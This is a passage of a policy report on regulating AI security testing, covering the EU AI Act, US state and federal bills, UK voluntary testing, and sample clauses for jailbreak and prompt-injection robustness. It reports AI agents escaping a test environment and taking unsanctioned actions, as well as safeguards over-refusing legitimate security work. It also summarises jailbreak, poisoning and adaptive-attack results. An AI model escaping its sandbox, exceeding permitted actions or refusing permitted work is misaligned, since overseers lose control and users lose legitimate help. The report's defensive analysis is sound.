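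Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires technical and organisational measures against accidents but only technical ones against attacks. Yet many defences depend on people, such as someone who reads attack reports and has the authority to switch a system off. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to take organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions, but it doesn't clearly require the provider to have its own response team.

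A provider can also show compliance with Article 15 with a certificate for its system under the EU's separate Cybersecurity Act, but only for the requirements the certificate covers. An authority that receives such a certificate should check whether the certifier looked at attacks on the model or just at conventional software security.

### The unfinished technical standards

The EU meant technical standards to supply the missing detail. A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has accepted and listed in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that it complies with the part of the Act the standard covers. Providers don't have to use the standards, but most will want that protection, so the standards' provisions on attack testing are likely to become the rule in practice.

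In 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the harmonised standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. CEN and CENELEC published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

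The standard that matters most for AI security testing is prEN 18282, a draft on cybersecurity. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a listing from the German standards body, shows that the public could comment on the draft until 15 July 2026. The summary in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* repeats Article 15's list of attacks and says the standard will provide "objective criteria" for decisions about technical solutions. It also covers organisational solutions, which would help with the gap that Nolte and colleagues found. Regulators will need to check whether the final text also sets a level of attack that defences must survive, because criteria for choosing defences are not the same thing.

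To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that drafts could skip the usual formal vote if the public consultation went well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), any comments from that consultation would then go into the next version. This is a reasonable way to have a standard before December 2027, but the first version may contain weaknesses that experts have already pointed out. Security research will also keep advancing faster than the standards. An authority that treats the first version as final could approve defences that attackers already know how to beat.

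### The largest general-purpose models

The AI Act's clearest testing duty is in Article 55, which has applied since August 2025. The duty covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of smaller general-purpose models have no security testing duty under the Act unless the Commission designates their model or it becomes part of a high-risk system.

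*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires these developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods. As part of this, they must carry out and document adversarial testing, so that they can find and reduce systemic risks. The developer must therefore attack its own model, or have someone else do it, and keep a record. Article 55 sets no maximum attack success rate or minimum number of testing hours, and it doesn't require an outside tester. A weak result is not in itself a breach, but ignoring one would be hard to reconcile with the separate duty to mitigate systemic risks.

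Article 55 also requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". An explanatory passage in the Act connects this with theft of the model, accidental leaks and the circumvention of safety measures, so the requirement plausibly covers jailbreaks. Nolte and colleagues ask whether "adequate" sets a lower standard than the "appropriate" level in Article 15. It probably doesn't, since the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions each use a single word for both.

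The EU AI Act does not exempt open-weight models from Article 55, so anyone testing one for systemic risk would have to consider what people could do with it after removing its refusals.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the models covered by Article 55. Signatories commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to go ahead with a model. Their safeguards must be robust against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model. They also agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator.

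The chapter, reproduced in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), recognises that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art". A signatory may use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out systemic risk with that method. This commitment is stronger than Article 15's, but it still describes the effort a developer must make without specifying what the model must withstand.

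Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Code leaves too many decisions to developers. Developers must justify their criteria for acceptable risk, but they also decide what counts as an adequate justification. She wants the EU to keep a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements, so that officials can compare companies. The list could help an official notice, for example, that one company stops testing after a week and another after a month, though it wouldn't directly make any model safer.

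She also describes the Code as creating a presumption of compliance, which overstates its legal effect. As the European Parliament's researchers explain, only harmonised standards create that presumption, and the Commission hasn't yet requested any for general-purpose models. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still disagree with them.

### What the AI Office can do

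The European Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. They have had to meet Article 55 since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Article 91* covers requests for documents, including the records of adversarial testing that Article 55 requires. A developer that supplies incorrect or misleading information can be fined. Test records are therefore more useful as evidence than a voluntary system card, although the developer still chose and ran the tests.

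Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, after consulting the board of national representatives. It can do this when documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The UK's AISI and America's CAISI instead depend on developers' cooperation for access to unreleased models and prototype safeguards.

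In July 2026, the European Commission set out the practical details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which allows it to demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. This access can match or exceed that of the developer's own employees. Developers must not impose constraints that seriously hinder the evaluation. That rule should cover problems like the faulty configuration that prevented AISI from checking GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

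The Commission can also make a developer turn off logging of the tests. This keeps the evaluation confidential and would make it harder for the developer to train a model on the test prompts to pass them. When choosing experts, the Commission has to consider shared ownership or staff and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably necessary because many of the best testers have worked for the companies.

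The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, though a recall would do little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

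Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and developers' representatives in the EU. It doesn't mention Article 55, which requires adversarial testing. The Commission can fine a developer that has skipped this testing, but it may have to run its own evaluation and find a serious risk before it can order a specific fix. It might be able to avoid that step by using its general power to restrict a model, though the developer would have grounds to challenge that.

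*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission used its first formal requests to ask developers how they protect models from security threats, allow independent external testing and monitor models after release. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Reporting duties are of limited use if a regulator learns of incidents from the press, so the Commission's response will matter for the companies that do report.

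Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office's powers extend to models still in testing, and several of the incidents in 2026 involved tests. The Commission says that developers' duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, points out that the Act is a product law built around placing things on the market, and he sees no consensus on how the Office can use its powers before then. The duty to assess risk during development seems fairly secure, but withdrawal or recall is harder to apply to an unreleased model.

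### State laws in the US

California passed the first of the US frontier laws in September 2025. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its main duties cover only those with annual revenue above $500 million. As passed, it requires these large developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must include how they approach "using third parties" to assess the risks and the effectiveness of their safeguards. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, to cover events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks.

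California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to say how far outside evaluators took part. It doesn't prescribe any particular security test, and a company could disclose that it made little use of outside evaluators and still comply. But a company must follow its own published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A promise to test therefore has some legal force, which also gives companies a reason to promise little and to word it vaguely.

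Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. Finding a working jailbreak doesn't by itself count as such an incident, so the office may not learn about the weaknesses that precede these incidents.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach as a way to gather evidence while the technology changes quickly. Under it, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies verify their claims. The argument for disclosure is strong, because companies hold most of the evidence and fixed rules could soon become obsolete. Verification is less developed. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluation, and a state that can't test a model will have trouble telling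 whether a well-written framework describes good safeguards.

SB 53 has inspired similar legislation in New York and Illinois. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators first passed would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, leaving courts to decide how much risk is unreasonable. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's, so it too depends largely on what companies choose to write in their safety frameworks. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

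### Federal tests and bills in the US

The federal government has no general power to make developers test their models before release. In August 2026 it completed a voluntary testing framework that President Trump had ordered on 2 June. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests assess what advanced models could do in a cyberattack.

These are capability tests, so they don't measure how well a model's safeguards work. A company shouldn't present participation in the framework as evidence of strong safeguards, and a buyer or state official shouldn't accept it as such.

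Members of Congress have put forward three broader proposals, and none had become law by 4 December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much control they would give the government:

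- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models unintentionally do to third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

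Of these, the MONITOR Act would change security testing the most, because a developer would need to satisfy an official before release instead of explaining itself afterwards. The regulator would also have to decide what evidence is enough, a question legislators elsewhere have mostly avoided. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

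### Voluntary testing in the UK and a proposal in Australia

No UK law requires developers to let AISI, one of the most experienced government testers, test their models. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI already received early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), he defended the voluntary system but didn't rule out legislation.

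Since then a parliamentary committee has called for an AI bill, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that agreement on international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). The UK therefore looks unlikely to make testing mandatory soon.

Voluntary access has produced much of the best public evidence on safeguards, and companies may be more open with a tester that can't fine them. But a company can stop cooperating at any time. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic gave AISI no access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. Whatever the reason, AISI had no legal power to require access.

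If the UK does legislate, it will have to decide what developers must submit for testing. A test of the model alone could not have revealed the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI recorded in its July 2026 cyber tests, because the agents needed tools and an internet connection to take them. eWeek therefore asks whether a testing law should cover the agent as well as the model. Nolte and colleagues found much the same problem in Article 15.

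For AI security more generally, the UK relies on guidance in the government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which addresses risks including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The code is also voluntary, but the government intended it to feed into a global standard from the European standards body ETSI. Purchasers could write that standard into contracts. Australia has a proposed law on AI evaluation, but its parliament has not passed it.

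### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who must test | Against what | Who checks | Who sees the results | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers | Attacks such as poisoning and adversarial examples, to an "appropriate" level | The provider or an outside assessor, then national authorities | Authorities; customers get the tested security level in the instructions | Correction or withdrawal; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
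| EU, largest general-purpose models (in force) | Developers | Systemic risks, with state-of-the-art methods | AI Office | AI Office on request | Mitigation, restriction or recall; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California's SB 53 (in force); New York and Illinois have similar frameworks | Large developers, as far as their own frameworks provide | Catastrophic risks | State officials | The public, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation in California, including breaches of the developer's framework |
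| US federal framework (voluntary) | Nobody; the government invites developers | Hacking capability, not safeguards | Federal government | Federal government | No penalty for declining |
| Three US federal proposals (not law) | Developers of advanced models | Evaluations still to be set | A new Commerce Department regulator | The regulator | The government could block a dangerous model |
| UK (voluntary) | Nobody; developers choose to give access | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | AISI | AISI and the developer; AISI publishes selected findings | No legal penalty |

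## How to word a robustness requirement

A law that requires only an "appropriate" level of security, as Article 15 does, lets developers decide how much is enough. Regulators who want to be more precise have six main options. They can ban known bypasses, cap the attack success rate, set a minimum effort for attackers, hold developers to their own stated practices, set a deadline for fixes, or limit what the whole system can do. A developer can satisfy any one of these rules without making its product much safer, so most regulators will need a combination. They will also need to adjust the numbers in the sample clauses to their own sector.

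### No known bypass

> A developer must not offer a model while it knows of a way to bypass the model's safeguards.

This rule is easy to enforce, because one working demonstration proves a breach. The US government came close to applying it in June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. The government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic shut it down for everyone to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argues that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

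Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but AISI's record of breaking the safeguards of every system it tested supports the claim. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, reports no known case of a machine learning system with a non-trivial task withstanding a well-resourced attack. FAR.AI had expected programs that play the board game Go to be unusually hard to exploit, because they are built to beat an opponent. Yet its attacking program beat a superhuman Go program in 97 per cent of games, after training with less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train that program.

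A ban on known bypasses also gives developers a reason not to look for them. And a developer can block the exact wording of a published attack while the underlying method still works. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report on FAR.AI's comparison of four companies' models, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assumed that developers had already blocked the published wording, so they rebuilt known methods in new wording before testing.

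Their report also contains a narrower and more practical rule, the FAR.AI Minimal Standard. In the form of a clause, it might read:

> No attack method on the regulator's list, alone or combined with others on the list, may reliably produce help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

FAR.AI's list has 67 techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The testers tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an expert, and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one of five subjects. Of the expert's 500 combinations, 385 were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so two of the four companies could already meet such a rule.

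According to Timm and colleagues, a model that fails their standard lacks state-of-the-art defences, but a model that passes isn't necessarily secure. They left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, which require more resources but work better against strong defences. The standard is therefore useful as a minimum, and a regulator could adopt something like it now.

### A maximum attack success rate

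> An approved tester may succeed at no more than 5 per cent of a confidential set of harmful tasks, with up to 100 attempts at each task.

A numerical limit lets a regulator compare products and follow them over time. It suits systems that face a steady stream of attacks, such as spam filters and agents that read email.

A robustness requirement has to state how many attempts the attacker gets. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had 10 attempts. If those attempts were independent, only about 7 per cent of single attempts would succeed, and a developer would prefer to publish the lower figure.

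Developers can also lower the rate by training the model on the test prompts, by refusing almost everything, or by improving only the subject that the regulator measures. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert-designed jailbreaks that worked for biology fell from 10 to zero, while defenses in the other four subjects stayed about as weak or got weaker. The company may have prioritized biology for its own reasons, but a regulator that measured only biology would have seen complete success.

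Whether developers can meet a limit depends on the figure. In Gray Swan's hijacking tests, GPT-6 Astra would have met a limit of 10 per cent over 15 attempts, but GPT-5.6 Sol would not. Neither would have met a limit of 1 per cent. A new attack can also put a compliant product in breach overnight, through no particular fault of the developer. It seems fairer to require developers to repair a product in breach, and to fine those that don't.

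### A minimum attacker effort

> Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse must take an independent expert team with ordinary customer access at least 40 hours of work, or £10,000 in labour and computing.

Safeguards mostly work by making people give up, and this rule directly measures how well they do that. AISI's results show that developers can greatly increase the effort an attack takes. At £100 an hour, the 10 minutes of expert work that broke one leading system would cost about £17, and the seven hours that broke another would cost about £700. Timm and colleagues put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

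A cost of £700 would deter someone who is merely curious, but Clymer and colleagues plan for a more determined attacker in their example safety case. Their novice has little relevant experience and up to $30,000, and they count only attempts on which the novice spends more than two weeks. Such a person could afford to pay an expert for a day's work.

Sharing lowers the cost much further. Suppose an expert spends £700 finding a jailbreak and posts it online, where 20 people a day start using it. The discovery costs £35 per user if the developer blocks it after one day, but only about £1.17 per user if the developer takes 30 days, because 600 people have used it by then. Only the expert has paid anything. Fast repair also makes continued access expensive. If each repair forces the attacker to spend another seven hours, or £700, then 30 days of access costs £21,000 when each jailbreak works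 for one day, compared with £700 when a single jailbreak works throughout. The cost of discovery therefore protects people only if the developer detects and fixes jailbreaks quickly.

Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that pays people who report jailbreaks, updates its models every 24 hours, and bans suspicious accounts. It also buys jailbreaks on the black market when the price falls to what a novice might pay, although this rewards the sellers. To measure the effect of bans without constantly interrupting the red team, the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds the time they would have needed to replace it.

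A developer could meet an effort rule by hiring slow or inexperienced testers, so the clause needs to specify their skills and tools. The clause measures effort in money as well as hours because AISI has automated the search for universal jailbreaks.

### A duty to follow stated practices

> The developer must publish its practices for testing and repairing safeguards, follow them, and keep records that show it has done so.

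In rough terms, California's SB 53 lets companies update their practices as attacks change and lets officials prove a breach from documents, without laboratory tests. Any developer can comply, which is also the rule's weakness.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for promising that its model will "robustly" resist manipulation and malicious requests without defining "robustly". The paper also asks for a description of the attackers and their resources. With a promise this vague, a developer could test for an afternoon, judge the model robust and be in compliance, while a competitor that promised a month of testing and stopped after three weeks would be in breach.

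Regulators can prevent the emptiest promises by specifying what a developer's practices must include. At a minimum, the developer should state which attacker it is defending against, how long it will test, and what result would stop a release.

### A maximum time to fix

> Within 24 hours of receiving a credible report of a universal jailbreak, the developer must block it or restrict the affected service. Within 14 days, the developer must show that close variants also fail.

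A deadline for fixing reported jailbreaks doesn't require anyone to predict future attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. A deadline therefore has to come with a reporting channel, or companies may never receive the reports that start it.

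Deadlines measured in days look realistic for a model that runs on the developer's own computers. OpenAI, for example, repaired ChatGPT Agent quickly. A maker of cars or medical devices may need longer to test an update, but it could switch off the affected function in the meantime.

The right deadline also depends on how much damage attackers can do before it expires. Clymer and colleagues allow one month, a figure they call arbitrary, but they also require the developer to estimate how much the risk could grow in that month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. That condition is sensible because an attacker who gets an answer that could help build a weapon still has it even if the developer fixes the jailbreak the next day.

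A developer can weaken this rule by blocking only the wording in a report, which the duty to test close variants addresses. A developer can also dispute that the report is credible, so a regulator could count the deadline from the day the report arrives and let the developer argue about it afterwards.

### Limits on the whole system

> An agent that reads messages or web pages from outside the organisation must not send out confidential data or make payments unless a person approves each action.

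This kind of rule limits the damage when attacks succeed. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes what security researchers call the "lethal trifecta": access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted material, and the power to act across systems. If an agent lacks one of these, a hidden instruction can do much less harm. An organisation can impose such limits today, though the agent becomes less useful.

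Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most businesses should start with the system around the model. Training a classifier to resist attack can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Suppose a normal model is right 95 per cent of the time, 1 per cent of its inputs are attacks, all of those attacks succeed, and a successful attack does the same harm as any other error. A robust model is worth having only if it is at least 94.05 per cent accurate, because it can give up at most 95 per cent × 1 per cent, or 0.95 percentage points, of accuracy.

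The result depends heavily on what an attack costs. Raff and colleagues point out that a fraudulent loan can cost a bank far more than an honest mistake, because the fraudster moves the money out of reach. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, then by the same equation the robust model can be about 48 percentage points less accurate, before counting the cost of training. A regulator therefore needs to know a bank's likely losses before applying the paper's general advice to it.

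In one of Raff and colleagues' case studies, criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to fool a tax office's face recognition, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. The researchers suggest that the office could have designed the system better by registering people in person and giving each of them a cryptographic key. They also recommend restricting who can query a model, having people check a random sample of its decisions, and digitally signing training data so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.

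They accept that some organisations need robust models, including banks, governments, and companies whose models end up inside other companies' products. Antivirus software is one example, because attackers can buy a copy and study it at home. However, they consider data poisoning unrealistic for most businesses, partly because an attacker might have to change a lot of data, but later experiments poisoned language models with about 250 documents. They also argue that anyone able to alter a medical scan unnoticed could more easily alter the patient's record. That is less convincing for insurance fraud, where a dishonest clinic submits its own scans.

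System limits do little against a jailbreak when the answer itself is harmful, such as instructions for a weapon. They can also be in place without working. For example, a person who has to approve 300 actions a day will probably start clicking "yes" without reading, so the clause should require approval only for the few actions that could do serious damage.

### Why no rule can work like a crash test

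*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators are mistaken to treat AI tests like car safety tests. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h will also protect them at 30 km/h, because physics links the two. No comparable theory links a deep learning model's behaviour on one input to its behaviour on another. The paper describes a hypothetical talking toy that passes a safety test by refusing every dangerous request. In the test, all the dangerous requests contain the word "help" and none of the safe ones do. The toy may have learned only to refuse requests containing that word, in which case it would answer a dangerous request without it.

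One proposal is that a person should oversee every high-risk use, however well the model does in tests, and that low-risk products should carry warning labels. Both measures were designed for malfunctions and work less well against attackers. A human overseer may not notice a well-disguised attack, and a warning label does not protect the victims of a user who wants to cause harm.

Stanovsky and colleagues are right that a pass can't guarantee safety, but they go too far in suggesting that test results predict nothing. Timm and colleagues found that random attacks and expert-designed attacks tended to succeed against the same models in the same subjects (a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations of model and subject). Both sets of attacks came from the same list of techniques and the figure covers only the two weaker models, so it doesn't show how a model would perform against a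 completely new attack. It does suggest that testing with random attacks can reveal where a model is weak. A regulator can use tests to reject poor products, but should let every pass expire when the model changes or a new type of attack appears.

### Choosing a combination

| Form of rule | Best use | How a developer could comply without becoming safer | Can developers meet it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
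| No known bypass | A minimum standard, limited to listed attacks | Stop looking, or block exact wordings | Not in general; some can for listed attacks |
| Maximum success rate | Agents and filters that face repeated attacks | Train on the test, or refuse too much | Yes, if the limit is realistic |
| Minimum attacker effort | Serious misuse of closed models | Hire weak testers | Yes, for hours or days of expert work |
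| Stated practices | New products without agreed tests | Promise very little | Yes |
| Maximum time to fix | Models the developer hosts | Dispute reports, or fix one wording | Usually |
| Limits on the whole system | Agents, and decisions about money or access | Add approvals that nobody reads | Yes, at some cost in convenience |

For a leading chatbot, a sensible requirement would be that listed attacks must fail, new ones must take a minimum amount of effort, and fixes must meet a deadline. An agent that handles email or payments first needs limits on what it can access, with a maximum attack success rate as a further check. A small company that builds on someone else's model can't do much about the model's training, so it makes more sense to regulate what the company connects the model to.

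### The cost to legitimate users

A stricter rule gives a developer more reason to refuse anything doubtful. Before letting Fable 5 return, Anthropic (2026) worked with the government on a new filter that, in over 99 per cent of cases, blocks the technique Amazon had reported. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. Anthropic says the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, so the filter may inconvenience legitimate users for a fairly small gain in security.

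Even an accurate filter can block many more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose that one in every 1,000 requests about software security is malicious, and that a filter stops 99 per cent of the malicious requests and 1 per cent of the others. Out of a million requests, it would stop 990 malicious ones and 9,990 legitimate ones, or about ten legitimate requests for each malicious one. That ratio may be acceptable when the threat is biological weapons, but too high when it is minor software flaws.

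techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by a software engineer, describes the effect on one user. The engineer asked Claude Code to look for security problems in a product he was responsible for. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. To apply for an exemption, he would have had to submit identity documents, give up any special limits on data retention, and wait several business days for an answer that might be no. He points out that criminals can use open-weight models with the refusals removed. His account can't show how common the problem is, but Astra's very low score on defenders' tasks with ordinary access suggests that it is more than one person's bad luck.

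Monitoring also reduces privacy. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. A rule that requires quick detection will push other companies to keep more data.

A regulator can limit these costs with a second clause:

> The developer must report how often its safeguards refuse legitimate requests from a set chosen by the regulator, and must decide applications for vetted access within two working days.

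### Safeguards as a way to buy time

The main argument for requiring safeguards that will eventually fail is that they give society time to prepare. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while taking as given which abilities exist and how widely they have spread. For example, software companies could use a new model to find and fix flaws in their products before criminals get a model equally good at finding them.

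One objection is that the time may be too short. Open-weight models recently trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, and a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years can't do much in that time.

People may also waste the time that safeguards give them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that efforts to make society more resilient to AI are uneven and largely untested, and that the balance between AI's uses in attack and defence remains uncertain. A safeguard rule binds the developer, but most of the preparation falls to hospitals, banks and utilities, which may not know they have a deadline. If the safeguards also block defenders, as happened to techtipsy, they slow the people who are supposed to use the delay.

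The argument that safeguards give defenders time to prepare is strongest for hacking, where defenders can repair specific flaws, and weaker for biological weapons, where preparation can take years. It is a good reason to require safeguards even though they will eventually fail, but a poor reason to accept weak ones, which provide less time. A regulator relying on this argument should decide how long the delay needs to be and who has to do what before it ends, and should give defenders early access to the model.

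### Rules for open-weight models

A duty to patch can't guarantee fixes to copies of a model that people have already downloaded. When the US government objected to Fable 5, Anthropic could switch it off for every customer, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and ask people to use it. A regulator can still require companies to add filters and fix jailbreaks when they host an open-weight model for customers, but this won't affect someone who runs a private copy.

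The most important decision is therefore whether the developer may publish the weights at all. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, makes a similar point about export controls, which can still work but only if governments apply them at the right points. A release rule might read:

> Before publishing a model's weights, the developer must test the model with its refusals removed and after further training. The developer may publish them only if the model gives no substantial help with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks beyond what existing open-weight models give.

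The case for a strict rule is that a mistaken release cannot be reversed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of access, with open release only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be effectively mitigated. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists insufficient safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in the country's approach to AI safety.

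Few highly capable models could meet the standard in *Beyond the Binary* today, so requiring proof that a model meets it would in effect ban most of them. People can remove refusals cheaply, and developers haven't yet shown that filtering the training data works well enough for general chatbots.

A ban on open-weight models would have drawbacks. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, warns that restrictions could make advanced AI less transparent, slow research on safety and security, and drive investment and talent to more permissive countries. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* adds that open weights give startups, teachers and governments tools they might not otherwise get, and let independent researchers test models directly. In FAR.AI's security tests, for example, Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken open-weight model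 to draft harmful requests and other open-weight models to rate them, because closed models frequently refused.

The sample clause compares a new model with existing ones, so it doesn't ban releases that add little danger. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small steps could add up to a large increase in risk. A regulator could close this loophole by fixing the baseline on a certain date and moving it only after a review.

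National rules also have limited reach. The committee notes that companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A strict British rule would stop few of these companies' releases, though Britain could still regulate companies that host the models for British customers. For the most dangerous abilities, a release rule will be much more effective if the United States and China adopt it too.

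## How to specify a test that can be relied on

A limit such as "5 per cent over 100 attempts" means little until someone specifies the test. Two laboratories can apply the same limit to the same model in good faith and disagree about whether it passed, because one gave its attackers more time or counted different answers as harmful. A regulator who writes the specification before testing begins also stops the developer from choosing the set-up that gives the best result afterwards.

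### The claim being tested

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, reviewed 74 studies and surveyed 128 practitioners about what a robustness audit should cover. They say a testable claim names the system or component, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions, and the acceptable result. "Our assistant is robust to manipulation" leaves most of these out, but it could be narrowed to "A customer with an ordinary account cannot make the assistant reveal another customer's address within 1,000 messages", which specifies all four.

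The regulator has to decide whether the claim being tested covers the model or the whole product, and whether it concerns what the system says or what it does. For an agent that makes payments, the useful claim is usually about the whole product's actions. If the risk is that a system will help someone with weapons, the useful claim is about the system's answers.

One way to check whether a claim can be tested is to ask the developer, before the test, what result would make it withdraw the claim. If the developer can't name one, the claim is too vague. A conclusion is also unreliable if it is broader than the test conditions support, as when a company presents tests on blurred photographs as evidence of security against fraudsters.

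### What the attacker can see and know

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels of access. An attacker may see only the system's output, see the probabilities behind that output as well, or have the whole model to study. A regulator can usually choose a level by asking what access a real attacker could get by buying a subscription.

How much the attacker knows about the defence is a separate choice. One defence in the study depended on a hidden check that its designers assumed attackers wouldn't know about. An automated attack got past it 76 per cent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95 per cent when the attacker had full knowledge of it. Secrecy helped a little, but it may not last, because employees change jobs and attackers can study a product for months. It is safer to give testers the details. If the developer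 wants credit for secrecy, the report can include a second figure from tests run without those details.

The threat model is too weak if real attackers could easily get more access than the testers had. For example, if a product runs on an open-weight model, attackers can practise on their own copy, so a test that uses only the customer chat window misses an obvious route of attack.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

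Developers often test a defence by running a fixed set of published attacks against it. Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

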